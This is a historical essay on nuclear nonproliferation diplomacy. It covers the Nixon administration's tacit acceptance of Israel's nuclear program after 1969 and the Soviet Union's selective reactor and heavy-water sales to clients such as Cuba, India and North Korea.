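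The two departments agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and promise privately not to build weapons. They did not expect it to give up the ability to build them, because nobody could make Israel destroy its designs or its scientists forget what they knew. The State Department was even willing to treat Israel as complying with the treaty so long as it did not finish making a bomb. The study set out these options:

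- Leave Israel alone, on the theory that it would not deploy nuclear weapons unless its security got much worse.
- Keep trying to persuade it, which had not worked so far.
- Promise to meet all its future needs for conventional arms if it stopped. Israel had so far obtained all its important arms requirements from the United States anyway, and probably expected that to continue.
- Threaten to cut off those arms.
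- Offer a security guarantee. This would commit the United States to defend a country whose actions it did not control, and Congress was unlikely to approve.
- Propose to Moscow that it limit arms sales to the Arab states in return for an Israeli halt. Moscow had so far shown no interest in limiting them without a peace settlement.

The Defense Department wanted to threaten the arms supply from the start. Israel had few other suppliers it could trust, and its forces were so far ahead of the Arab armies that it could wait a year for new aircraft without much danger. Defense officials also thought that Israel's generals would not want to lose a reliable source of aircraft for the sake of nuclear missiles. They estimated about a 75 percent chance of getting Israeli assurances without a public confrontation, but did not explain how they reached that figure.

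State Department officials thought that threatening to withhold the jets would backfire. If Israel were short of conventional weapons, they reasoned, it would have more reason to want nuclear ones, and it would guess that no president could withhold arms for long while Arab attacks continued. They also wanted to save some pressure because they expected to need it to make Israel accept a peace settlement. They proposed to start with persuasion and leave the threat implicit. The department's political-military bureau disagreed, arguing that Israel would pay little attention unless the United States mentioned the jets at the outset.

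Defense had the stronger argument on timing, since the threat to withhold the Phantoms would be much weaker once Israel had them. By the summer Richardson had moved closer to Defense's view. On 14 July the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, wrote to Laird that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" that left American security in Israeli hands. Yet even Packard had said at a June meeting that the United States could live with secret research and development if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy weapons.

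### Why Kissinger would settle for secrecy

On 19 July, Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969) that Israel would probably have 24 to 30 French-designed surface-to-surface missiles by the end of 1970, ten of them with nuclear warheads, according to The Washington Times (2009). A CIA representative had given similar figures in June and said that Israel already had eleven missiles.

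The Jerusalem Post's *Nixon was concerned over Israeli nukes* quotes him warning that the Israelis, whose survival was in real danger, were more likely than almost anyone to use nuclear weapons. He was also concerned that Israel might have stolen nuclear material from the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts* quotes him as writing that the United States would "ideally" halt Israeli possession of nuclear weapons. But he thought Washington might have to accept less, for three reasons.

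Israel's nuclear program might already have gone too far to stop. Kissinger hoped to persuade Israel to sign the NPT, but only by pointing out that the treaty's loopholes would let weapons research continue.

Kissinger called public knowledge of Israel's bomb "almost as dangerous as possession itself". If the Arab states learned of it, they would want their own and would turn to Moscow for weapons or a nuclear guarantee. According to Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes*, Moscow might not want to pay for an Arab program, and so might prefer not to know. Kissinger concluded that the minimum American aim might be to keep Israel's possession from becoming "an established international fact".

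The remaining difficulty was whether to withhold the Phantom jets. Kissinger accepted that Israel would not take the United States seriously unless the Americans were prepared to hold back something Israel badly needed. But if Nixon withheld the Phantoms, Israel's supporters would demand to know why. He could refuse to explain and face their anger, or explain and reveal the Israeli bomb. The United States now had its own interest in keeping the bomb secret, which ruled out its most effective means of pressure.

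Burr and Cohen were unsure whether Nixon ever received the memorandum. According to the State Department's *The Rogers Plan*, Kissinger sent it to Nixon for action, and Nixon approved guidance for a meeting with Rabin, then cancelled a National Security Council committee's planned discussion of the subject. Either way, Nixon had already made the main decision. On 16 July Kissinger had told Richardson that the president was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage.

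Nobody has found a document in which Nixon explains why he accepted Israel's bomb. In the National Security Archive's *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?*, Cohen and Burr suggest that he thought nuclear weapons tolerable in the hands of close allies, and that he may have given some Israelis personal assurances before he took office. The Nixon Foundation notes that he also feared another Middle East war could bring the nuclear powers into conflict, but his officials used this as an argument for stopping Israel.

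Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July. Richardson called the program a threat to American national security and made three requests, with no penalty for refusing them. The two men turned down Rabin's request for early delivery of the jets but did not threaten the sale itself. Rabin did not answer the three requests until October.

| What Richardson asked for | What Israel answered |
|---|---|
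| An assurance that not introducing nuclear weapons meant not possessing them | Introduction meant changing from a non-nuclear-weapon country into a nuclear-weapon country |
| Progress towards signing the NPT | The new government would study the matter after the elections |
| An assurance that Israel would not produce or deploy the Jericho missile | No operational deployment for at least three years, because of a French embargo and other factors |

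Israel's answer on possession was evasive. Rabin said its wording followed the NPT, but because of the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states, Israel could keep that promise with any number of bombs. Rabin had earlier told Kissinger that Israel would "not become a nuclear power". Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own wording.

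### The meeting of 26 September 1969

Nixon had put off the subject until his meeting with Golda Meir, Israel's new prime minister. By then Israel had begun to receive the Phantoms. The State Department advised him to ask Meir for the same assurances as before, although it had written in its own briefing papers that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". The two leaders met alone in the Oval Office while Kissinger, Rogers and Rabin talked elsewhere.

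No written agreement or record of Nixon's conversation with Meir has come to light in either country. Nixon told the American ambassador in Israel that he had dictated an account. When the ambassador and Sisco tried to get it, Kissinger wrote on the request, "have never seen". Meir refused to discuss what she and Nixon had said.

The best evidence comes from Kissinger's memoranda to Nixon in the following weeks. On 7 October he reminded Nixon that the president had emphasized to Meir that Israel should make "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and should not begin testing. This followed Rabin's terms of November 1968 rather than Warnke's. In November Kissinger advised that Israel's answers would give the administration a "rationale for standing down". It could now record internally that Israel had promised to remain a non-nuclear state. On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that,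 in light of Nixon's talk with Meir, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". He also asked for an assurance that Washington would not link the treaty to arms sales, but Kissinger did not commit himself.

Cohen and Burr, who acknowledge that they are speculating, think it likely that Nixon asked for candor and that Meir more or less admitted that Israel had the bomb, perhaps adding that it was a last resort. She had believed since the early 1960s that Israel should tell the Americans the truth. Many years later, Nixon said on television that he had known for certain that Israel had the bomb, but he did not say how. The inference is reasonable, because the pressure stopped and Rabin cited the meeting as the reason for refusing the treaty. But nobody outside the room knows whether Nixon and Meir made an explicit bargain or simply understood what the other would tolerate.

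The White House also ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them. In June 1970 a member of the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to schedule the next one. By 1975 the CIA was convinced that Israel had produced nuclear weapons, but the State Department declined to tell Congress, even in a classified hearing. Its officials feared that a leaked statement would be taken as fact and cause serious trouble in the Middle East and among American allies.

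Johnson came close to tolerance in 1968, since he had warnings of the program and rejected the strongest available means of slowing it. Nixon is a clearer case of tolerance. He had better intelligence, a plan from his officials, and grounds in the sale letters for carrying it out.

### Bargain or surrender

One reading is that Nixon made a worthwhile bargain. Israel could keep its bomb as long as it did not test it, declare it or otherwise make it visible. Cohen and Burr point out that Israel has kept to this, sometimes at considerable risk. On the second day of the October 1973 war, when Egyptian and Syrian forces were advancing, the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, is said to have proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration. Meir refused, according to an aide to one of the ministers present.

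Rabin's argument that a secret weapon cannot deter supports this reading, because it implies that Israel gave up a lot by keeping its weapon secret. The May 1969 study had concluded that Israel was building a force it would eventually have to make public.

On the other reading, Nixon gave in to a fait accompli. Israel probably had a device two years before the meeting and had decided on its own not to test. Washington had asked Israel to sign the treaty, forgo nuclear weapons and stop its missiles. Israel did none of these, and Washington lost the visits as well. Richardson noted that even the delay in deploying missiles was little more than a statement of what Israel already intended. Burr and Cohen conclude that Nixon left the United States with no leverage when he ruled out using the jets as pressure.

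The terms favor the second reading, because Israel appears to have conceded nothing in 1969 that Rabin had not offered Warnke in 1968. Israel also had its own reasons for secrecy, so it would have needed little persuading to stay silent. Cohen traces this secrecy to Ben-Gurion and to a tension between the resolve to have the bomb and caution about the consequences.

Still, the understanding with Nixon probably gave Israel another reason to maintain the restraint it was already showing. A government's preferences can change, especially in a war, and after 1969 an Israeli prime minister who considered a test had to weigh the possible loss of American arms and diplomatic support.

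Whether he could have got more is uncertain. If Israel had a device by 1967, no threat in 1969 could have kept it from getting one, and inspections were too limited to verify a promise to dismantle it. Defense officials might have won a signature on the NPT, which would have brought in IAEA inspectors, but the better time to press was between 1963 and 1966. Kennedy saw this more clearly than his successors, although he didn't ask Israel to halt its program either.

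### The flash of 22 September 1979

Ten years after the meeting, an American satellite may have detected Israel breaking the rule against testing. The Vela satellites monitored the atmosphere for nuclear explosions, which produce a double flash of light because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. In the early hours of 22 September 1979, one satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean somewhere between the South Atlantic and the southern Indian Ocean. The signal suggested a small explosion of a few kilotons. Vela satellites had recorded dozens of such flashes before, and all had turned out to be nuclear tests.

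Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel, acting separately or together. South Africa had prepared a test site two years earlier, but by most accounts it did not yet have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Israel had nuclear weapons, and its close military ties with South Africa could have given it access to remote waters.

President Jimmy Carter's science adviser convened a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina of MIT. They found that the satellite's two light sensors disagreed about the brightness of the second flash in a way they would not expect from a distant explosion. They also had no confirmed radioactive debris. In 1980 they concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though they could not rule one out. Their preferred explanation was that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

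Many government scientists rejected this, and the Defense Intelligence Agency also thought a nuclear explosion was the most likely explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that seemed to come from an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of Africa. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico had detected an unusual ripple in the upper atmosphere that morning. In 2018 the physicists Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright added an analysis of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, which had grazed where rain could have brought down fallout. They argued that the iodine and the underwater sounds together made a strong case for a nuclear test.

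The evidence for an explosion now looks better than the evidence for a meteoroid, partly because the panel's explanation required a chance event that looked very much like a bomb. Israel has never acknowledged a test, and the evidence that it was responsible is weaker, since it rests mainly on which countries had the means. Carter came to suspect Israel, writing in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed the Israelis had tested a device in the ocean near southern Africa.

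Carter had strong reasons not to press the question of whether Israel had tested a nuclear weapon. He had helped broker a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt that March, he was seeking re-election, and he had made nonproliferation one of his main causes. A finding that Israel had tested could also have triggered a cutoff of aid under the 1977 Glenn amendment. The White House publicly emphasized the doubt and took no action against anyone. None of this shows that the Ruina panel was dishonest.

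If Israel did test, it broke the promise that Kissinger had recorded in 1969, but by choosing a remote site it kept the part that mattered most to Washington. The evidence remained in dispute, so no Arab government had to respond to an Israeli bomb as an established fact. India announced its 1974 test, which left no such doubt. The 1969 understanding seems to have worked as a rule against visible tests, and the United States had as much interest as Israel in avoiding proof of one.

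### What Washington gained and paid

Washington gained more than forty years without a declared Israeli test. In 1969 American officials had predicted that if Israel openly armed itself, the Arab states would probably leave the NPT and announce weapons programs, the Soviet Union would come under pressure to protect those states, and India, Japan and perhaps Australia would have a new argument against signing the treaty.

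Egypt instead signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1981. Secrecy probably helped, because an Arab government could leave the matter alone as long as nobody confirmed that Israel had the bomb. But secrecy doesn't fully explain Egypt's decision, since the same officials thought the Arab states would need at least ten years to build a weapon even with a lot of foreign help. Secrecy also didn't stop Iraq from starting a weapons program.

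Accepting Israel's bomb also caused problems within the American government. Officials kept working for a policy the president had dropped, and the State Department kept from Congress what the CIA believed. The National Security Archive notes that the US government still declined to comment on Israel's nuclear status in 2014, when outside estimates put the country's arsenal at about 80 warheads.

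The charge of a double standard did the United States more harm. The State Department had warned Nixon that most of the world would hold the United States responsible, "however unjustly", if Israel became known as a nuclear power. Arab governments had accepted inspections of their own nuclear sites and saw Washington press other countries to join the NPT while shielding Israel from criticism at the treaty's review conferences. From 1974 Egypt campaigned at the United Nations for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, which would have required Israel to disarm.

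The Arab states got their best chance to press the complaint in 1995, when NPT members had to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its initial twenty-five years. The United States wanted to make it permanent, preferably without a divisive vote. Egypt and other Arab members objected to binding themselves forever while Israel remained outside the treaty. They proposed a resolution that named Israel, but Washington would not accept it.

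As a compromise, the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It asked all states in the region that had not joined the treaty to do so and to accept full safeguards, but did not mention Israel by name. The conference adopted it on 11 May 1995, together with the decision to make the treaty permanent.

Washington thus had to make a public commitment in return for the exemption, twenty-six years after Nixon met Meir, and Arab governments could cite the resolution at every later review. The United Arab Emirates, Djibouti and Oman were also outside the treaty when the conference met, but all three had joined by early 1997, leaving Israel as the only state in the region outside it.

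## The Soviet Union and its clients under the treaty, 1965–1991

By the time the NPT opened for signature in 1968, Moscow no longer sold its clients the plants that make bomb material, but it still sold reactors, which many of them wanted. When deciding who could have one, Moscow considered whether a client had joined the treaty, but cared at least as much about whether it could control the client. It refused power plants to Romania and Vietnam even though both had joined, and promised two reactors to Cuba, which had not.

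### The Warsaw Pact and Romania

Among its clients, Moscow had the most control over its Warsaw Pact allies in Eastern Europe. East Germany finished its first nuclear power plant in 1966 and Czechoslovakia in 1972. Moscow also agreed in 1966 to build plants in Bulgaria and Hungary. *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*, a study by Szalontai and Radchenko based on Hungarian and Russian archives, says that Moscow controlled every stage of the fuel cycle in these countries. Plutonium from the light-water reactors it built there is also harder to use in a weapon than plutonium from a graphite reactor.

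The buyers also depended on Soviet engineers. In 1983 North Korea wanted Hungary to train North Korean staff at a new plant at Paks. The Hungarian foreign ministry thought this impossible, because the plant followed Soviet designs, used mostly Soviet machinery and would need Soviet experts to help run it for some time. This explanation was probably true, though it was also a convenient excuse.

Moscow could also limit what its allies sold to others. In 1978 Hungary planned to build a research reactor for Algeria, but Moscow said it would not supply the fuel until Algeria signed the NPT.

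Romania partly escaped this system. It asked for a power plant as early as 1965, but its leaders were pursuing an independent foreign and economic policy, and Moscow left it off the list. Romania then went to Britain, and later to the United States and Canada. It ratified the NPT in 1970, so it was still subject to safeguards. In 1980 it began building a Canadian plant at Cernavoda, which would not need Soviet enriched fuel because Canadian power reactors run on natural uranium and heavy water. In 1982 Moscow signed a contract to build Romania a plant after all, apparently to regain some of the influence over the program that it had lost by refusing earlier.

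### Egypt, Iraq and Libya

Moscow had less control in the Arab world over what happened after a sale. In 1957, after France and the United States had begun to help Israel, Moscow agreed to supply Egypt with an experimental reactor that was too small to make much plutonium. Egypt had left the Soviet camp and become an American partner by the time it ratified the NPT.

Iraq also got a small Soviet research reactor in the 1960s, and it joined the treaty in 1969. It bought a larger reactor from France in the 1970s, which Israel bombed in 1981, suspecting that Iraq meant to use it for weapons. Iraq had oil money and Western companies were willing to sell to it, so Soviet caution could do little to hold it back.

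Libya was the riskiest of the three, since its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had already tried to get nuclear weapons. Potter's *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation* describes a 1975 agreement under which Moscow would build Libya an atomic research center with a small reactor and train technicians for it. Libya ratified the NPT that May. Moscow probably made membership a condition of the agreement, as it did with Algeria, although the main evidence is the timing.

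If so, the condition took a while to have any effect. Libya did not conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA until 1980. Potter considers this a technical violation of the treaty, but notes many other members were just as late. The research reactor did not start up until 1981, so there was little to inspect in Libya before then.

Libya also wanted a nuclear power station. Newspapers reported from 1977 onwards that Moscow had agreed to build one, but in October 1984 the two governments were still negotiating. Moscow seems to have delayed deliberately, though Libya was also slow to pay its debts to Moscow.

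When the Federation of American Scientists, an advocacy group, criticized Soviet nuclear sales to Libya in 1978, the US arms control agency defended them, replying that the treaty allowed its members to buy reactors under safeguards. Moscow had also told Washington that it would follow the rules agreed among the main nuclear suppliers. Washington wanted more countries to join the treaty, so it could hardly object to a sale that met the treaty's terms.

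### Cuba's reactors

Although Cuba refused to sign the NPT, Moscow gave it a very small research reactor in 1969 and agreed in 1976 to build two 440-megawatt power reactors there. Construction of the power reactors began in 1983.

Szalontai and Radchenko compare Cuba with other clients that asked for power plants. They conclude that Moscow wanted a buyer to be fairly advanced technically as well as politically loyal and controllable, and that these qualities mattered at least as much as its attitude to the treaty. The record of who got what supports them:

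| Client | Position on the NPT | Power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary | Members | Moscow built or helped build them |
| Romania | Ratified in 1970 | Moscow held back from 1965, then signed a contract in 1982 |
| Vietnam | Joined in 1982 | Moscow refused in 1983 |
| Cuba | Refused to sign | Moscow agreed in 1976 |
| North Korea | Joined in December 1985 | Moscow refused until the mid-1980s, then agreed |

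Cuba therefore had a limited exemption from the rule that Moscow applied to Algeria. In 1980 it accepted IAEA safeguards on the power plant and on a Soviet research reactor. The agreements covered only specified items, but Cuba had no means of building another plant outside them. The used fuel was the weakest point, because one option, according to a 1983 trade report that Potter cites, was to leave it in cooling ponds in Cuba for longer than the usual two years.

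Moscow also moved slowly on the plant. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Curbing Spread of A-Arms* cited Potter's view that it was stalling, which he attributed to caution about nuclear exports and to earlier broken promises to build very large plants in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Outside observers would have had difficulty distinguishing deliberate stalling from ordinary delays.

### India and the heavy water

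India was friendly with the Soviet Union but was not a dependent client, and it mattered more to Moscow than Cuba did. *The Main Drivers of Soviet Foreign Policy Towards India, 1955–1991* (2024) names three Soviet motives: the hope of spreading communism there, competition with the United States, and rivalry with China. India was also a rival of China and had lost a border war to it in 1962. After China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, India asked Moscow, Washington and London for security assurances and got none.

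Moscow tried hard but failed to get India to sign the NPT, and in May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The evidence on whether Moscow knew beforehand is mixed. A Hungarian telegram of August 1974 (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1974) cites a Soviet official at the United Nations as the source for a report that India had given advance notice. Topychkanov, in *Interaction on Nuclear Nonproliferation in South Asia*, cites Hungarian sources for the claim that Moscow "applied strong pressure" to prevent the test. American diplomats at NATO had no information that India had told Moscow, but this does not contradict the Hungarian account, since India would have had good reason to keep such a warning from them. However, a Soviet official talking to an ally also had a reason to claim that his government had known about the test and tried to prevent it.

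Moscow publicly accepted India's description of the test as peaceful and never condemned it. An American diplomat told the Indian government that the United States did not think anyone could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a military one, but Potter points out that Washington's first response was also restrained. According to a Hungarian embassy report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, some Indian experts thought the test might even draw India closer to Moscow, because the other nuclear powers had reacted badly.

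Canada then stopped helping India's nuclear program, and India needed about 230 tons of heavy water to start the second reactor at its Rajasthan power station. In September 1976 Moscow agreed to sell it about 200 tons in instalments. The United States and Canada objected that the safeguards were too loose. They wanted permanent safeguards on any plant where India used the heavy water, even after the original water was gone. One American who took part in the talks claimed that Soviet officials had at first missed three ways India could get round their terms.

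Moscow shipped the first 55 tons in 1976. Western accounts disagree about whether this was before or after the American and Canadian protests. Moscow did not sign a contract for the next 75 tons until December 1977, a month after India accepted a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The last 70 tons followed under a 1978 contract.

Even then, the safeguards began only when India put the Soviet heavy water into the Rajasthan station. Potter thinks India may have bought it largely as insurance, hoping to make enough of its own to avoid inspection altogether. Moscow also did not ask India to put all its nuclear plants under safeguards. It supported that requirement in principle but would not impose it alone.

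Moscow went on selling nuclear supplies to India. In March 1979 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, offered India another 200 tons of heavy water and a 1,000-megawatt power plant. India bought more heavy water in 1980. *Ciphered Telegram No. 213, Embassy of Hungary in India* (1985), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, reports that Soviet sources thought India might be preparing to test a bomb. In 1988 Moscow agreed to build India two power reactors.

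Moscow's treatment of India is the closest Soviet parallel to Washington's tolerance of Israel. Szalontai's *The Elephant in the Room*, a study of Moscow and the Indian program, calls the Soviet attitude ambivalent. It quotes the Indian journalist Amalendu Das Gupta, who predicted in 1987 that if India unveiled a bomb, the Americans would be "angry" and the Russians "unhappy". Moscow did not help India make its explosive, and it obtained stricter safeguards than India wanted. But it does not seem to have threatened to withhold the Soviet arms on which India relied.

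### North Korea's research reactor

Moscow never trusted North Korea as much as it trusted Cuba, but it helped the country start nuclear research. North Korean scientists worked at the Dubna institute from 1956. In September 1959 Moscow signed a treaty to help set up a research center, nine months after South Korea ordered a research reactor from American companies. Work on North Korea's reactor began in 1962 or 1963.

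Relations were already deteriorating by then, and in late 1962 North Korea joined China in openly criticizing Soviet policy. The Soviet ambassador, Vasily Moskovsky, also had good reason to suspect that North Korea's leaders wanted a bomb. In August 1962 he told the foreign minister, Pak Song-ch'ol, about a Soviet proposal for a nonproliferation treaty. Pak asked who could impose such a treaty on countries that might be working successfully towards nuclear weapons, and objected that the Americans, who had a large stockpile, wanted to forbid "us" even to think about making such weapons.

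Soviet specialists heard similar things from the North Koreans. When one specialist warned them that their economy could not support a nuclear weapons program, they replied that a bomb would cost much less in North Korea than elsewhere because the workers would agree to go without pay for several years.

Moskovsky worried more about China. In September 1963 Soviet specialists told him that North Korea was determined to mine more uranium, whatever the expense. Its research reactor needed very little, so the specialists guessed that the ore would go to China. Moskovsky thought that Moscow was helping China just by sending specialists to North Korea.

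The Soviet specialists stayed in North Korea, with instructions to tell the North Koreans no more than they had to. Khrushchev had come to regret withdrawing his experts from China in 1960, and another withdrawal would have pushed North Korea closer to Beijing. China also could not yet match Soviet nuclear aid. Szalontai and Radchenko conclude that Moscow knew the danger and thought the political benefits were worth it. Moscow had helped China in the 1950s for the same reason, but this time it did not come close to promising a weapon.

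### Eighteen years of asking for a power plant

In 1967 North Korea began asking Moscow and its East European allies for a nuclear power plant, but they refused or evaded the request. The next year North Korea and Romania issued a joint communiqué that complained fairly openly about Moscow's reluctance to supply them.

North Korea also refused to join the NPT. Soviet diplomats asked whether it would like Japan, its former colonial ruler, to have nuclear weapons, but this argument had no effect. North Korea was also unwilling to give Moscow operating data from its research reactor. It joined the IAEA in 1974 with Soviet-bloc support, but membership did not oblige it to accept comprehensive safeguards.

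North Korea's requests became more aggressive in the mid-1970s. In trade talks with Moscow in early 1976, the deputy premier, Kong Chin-t'ae, demanded a plant in a manner that a Hungarian report called "extremely aggressive, definitely crude and insulting". In February two North Korean diplomats told Hungarian colleagues that their country already had nuclear-tipped missiles. The Hungarians do not seem to have believed them. A Soviet diplomat told the Hungarians that military considerations played a large part in the Soviet decision to refuse the plant.

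Szalontai and Radchenko suspect that North Korea was staging a war scare to make the great powers deal with Korea, but they think its interest in nuclear power was real. South Korea was building power plants, and the oil crisis had made imported energy, including Soviet oil, more expensive. If North Korea wanted the plant, the threats were a poor way to get it.

In the 1980s North Korean officials tried asking politely. In 1981 they asked Czechoslovakia to take 37 postgraduate students in subjects that included nuclear physics, isotope separation and enrichment facilities, and offered to pay all the costs. The Czechoslovaks said they could take none that year. The Hungarian ambassador in Pyongyang wondered what the students would do with such training, since North Korea had no industry that could use it.

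Kathryn Weathersby, who coordinated the Wilson Center's research on Korea, told Voice of America that the documents show the Soviets repeatedly trying to avoid giving North Korea nuclear technology. That is right about power plants, but Moscow was less careful about training people. Besides the scientists at Dubna, it trained North Korean army officers after 1966, hoping to reduce Chinese influence over them, and the officers learned about the practical side of nuclear warfare.

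### The bargain of 1985

Moscow changed its mind in 1984, when it was isolated, under pressure from the United States, and anxious to repair relations with North Korea. It began supplying the North with modern jet aircraft, having refused a request for MiG-25 fighters in 1981, and agreed to talk seriously about a power plant.

In February 1985 a delegation from the Soviet planning office spent eight days in Pyongyang and practically reached a preliminary agreement. The Hungarian embassy reported the terms and the remaining disputes:

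- Moscow would lend about $2 billion, and North Korea would contribute the same amount. North Korea wanted to pay 2 percent interest, and Moscow wanted 4 to 6 percent.
- Soviet experts would build the reactor and supervise its operation for the first five years.
- The Soviet Union would supply enriched uranium, at least for a time, and the IAEA would have the right to inspect.
- North Korea wanted the plant in five years. The Soviet side expected to need ten to twelve.

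North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985 and signed the reactor agreement with the Soviet Union on 25 December. Historians have usually treated this as a simple exchange of membership for reactors, but Szalontai and Radchenko disagree because Moscow had settled most of the terms ten months earlier. They accept that Moscow pressed North Korea to join the treaty, partly to avoid criticism for giving advanced technology to a country that had talked openly about wanting a bomb.

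The two versions are fairly compatible. Moscow could have decided to sell for diplomatic reasons in 1984 and still waited to sign until North Korea joined. The thirteen days between North Korea's joining and Moscow's signing suggest that it did. Moscow could not control North Korea as it controlled Cuba or Hungary, so it wanted international agreements to provide some of the control it lacked.

Neither side got much from the bargain. In May 1988 the two governments were still choosing a site for the plant, and Soviet officials blamed North Korea for the delay. The Soviet Union collapsed before anyone had built the plant. North Korea did not sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA until 1992, more than six years after joining the treaty. Its delay in signing mattered much more than Libya's had, because North Korea already had a reactor that could make weapons plutonium.

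### What Moscow could have done about Yongbyon

North Korea had built this reactor itself at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and started it in 1986. Szalontai and Radchenko call it an RBMK, the large water-cooled Soviet type, but specialists generally describe a small gas-cooled reactor based on a British design of the 1950s. It used natural uranium as fuel and graphite as the moderator. North Korea could not enrich uranium at the time, so it may have had no other practical choice. But the design was also good for making weapons plutonium, which the reactor later supplied for North Korea's first bombs.

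The historian Bruce Cumings points out that North Korea seldom extracted plutonium in the early years and put the reactor above ground, although it built many of its important military plants underground. Szalontai and Radchenko infer that North Korea wanted both electricity and the ability to make weapons. This seems likely, because a government that wanted only a bomb would hardly have spent eighteen years asking for light-water reactors that depended on Soviet fuel.

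Moscow knew from at least 1962 that North Korea wanted nuclear weapons. How much it knew about the work at Yongbyon is harder to establish. In 1979 Hungarian diplomats, who routinely passed valuable information about North Korea to Soviet colleagues, concluded that North Korea secretly planned to produce nuclear weapons. Szalontai and Radchenko suggest that by 1985 Moscow may have decided that North Korea would continue regardless, and that taking part would give the Soviet Union more influence.

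Moscow had few technical means of stopping North Korea's reactor, which did not need Soviet fuel. It had other leverage, because North Korea wanted Soviet aircraft, oil and credit. But North Korea could turn to China if Moscow pressed too hard, whereas South Korea had no other patron to turn to when Washington pressed it. Moscow had also just spent a year trying to win North Korea back.

Moscow asked North Korea to join the treaty but does not seem to have asked it to stop work at Yongbyon. If Soviet leaders understood what the reactor there was for, they were tolerating the program. They may instead have expected the treaty to bring inspectors fairly soon, in which case they misjudged. The published documents do not show which explanation is correct.

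### Two warnings

The superpowers sometimes warned each other about suspicious nuclear work in the other's camp. In August 1977 Moscow gave Washington intelligence that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The United States and other Western governments pressured South Africa, which cancelled the test.

The Los Angeles Times reports that in 1983 the United States, in turn, sent Moscow a diplomatic note objecting to nuclear aid the Soviets were about to give North Korea. Moscow replied that it had not realized the aid could help a weapons program, and it withheld or changed enough of the aid to satisfy Washington. The newspaper does not describe the aid. The reply is hard to believe, because Soviet officials had worried about North Korea's intentions for twenty years, but it let Moscow back down without admitting anything.

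In both cases one superpower supplied the information and the other had the influence. Moscow sold nothing to South Africa that it could threaten to cut off, and Washington had no aid to withdraw from North Korea. Each government also gave up very little by sending its warning. Cases where either government reported on its own client are much harder to find.

Nor did the warnings end the programs. South Africa went on to build its bombs, and North Korea finished its reactor.

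These exchanges were part of wider cooperation on nonproliferation. American and Soviet officials met five times between December 1982 and April 1985 to discuss the subject, including particular countries that worried them, and the meetings continued after the Geneva arms control talks broke down in late 1983. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told close colleagues that nonproliferation was the only "silk thread" still connecting the two countries, according to Topychkanov. Moscow also supported an American effort to tighten export controls on gas centrifuges.

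### Moscow and the American exemptions

Moscow had obvious grounds to complain that Washington tolerated the Israeli and Pakistani nuclear programs, and it made some public use of the Israeli case. In 1985 American officials feared that the Soviets and the Arab states would try to bar Israel from attending the NPT review conference as an observer, and that the United States might then walk out. But Moscow does not appear to have asked Washington, in their private talks, for permission to tolerate a nuclear program in one of its own client states.

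Moscow may have had little reason to ask. In the 1970s its list of countries likely to cause trouble was almost the same as the State Department's, and both lists included allies and friends. Moscow also had something to lose from an argument about double standards, because Washington could have brought up India.

In 1987 a Soviet diplomat in Delhi briefed colleagues from Warsaw Pact embassies that India was almost certain to cross the nuclear threshold. He warned that pro-Western countries, including Pakistan, Israel and South Africa, would then "openly" arm themselves with nuclear weapons, and that the West would accuse Moscow of having helped India. The word "openly" suggests that he assumed those countries had secret programs. Like Kissinger in 1969, he worried about what would happen if everyone had to acknowledge them.

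Each superpower also protected its friend at the United Nations. Pakistan regularly proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia, which India opposed. The United States voted for the proposal every time after 1977, which let it support nonproliferation in the region in a way that suited Pakistan. The Soviet Union abstained until its collapse, which let it avoid embarrassing India without voting against the idea.

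This was about as close as Moscow came to a matching exemption, and neither side seems to have negotiated it. In a joint statement in June 1990, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev supported efforts to stop proliferation in the Middle East, South Asia and southern Africa, and urged more countries to join the NPT.

Moscow claimed an exemption for India more openly after the Cold War. In 1992 the main nuclear suppliers adopted a rule that barred reactor sales to India. Russia began building two reactors there in 2002 despite objections from other suppliers, arguing that the 1988 Soviet agreement predated the rule. *Russia and the Global Nuclear Order* (Grajewski 2024) cites this as an example of Russia using its position among the suppliers to make room for exceptions.

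### Was Moscow stricter than Washington?

The main early defense of the Soviet nonproliferation record is Potter's 1985 study, which found that Soviet efforts had been wide-ranging and consistent since 1958 and that narrow self-interest did not explain all of them. Potter was arguing partly against Toby Trister Gati, who had written ten years earlier that Moscow did much less in practice than it promised. He still called the record "imperfect" because of Moscow's silence about India's nuclear test and its sales to Libya, Cuba and Argentina.

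The count of new nuclear powers seems to support him. *US alliance dynamics and nuclear proliferation in the Cold War*, a review of a book by the political scientist Alexander Lanoszka, notes that three informal American allies developed nuclear weapons in the later Cold War: Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. No Warsaw Pact member did. Lanoszka also published an article on proliferation among Soviet allies in 2018. The comparison looks less favorable to Moscow once it includes China, which had Soviet help, and North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006.

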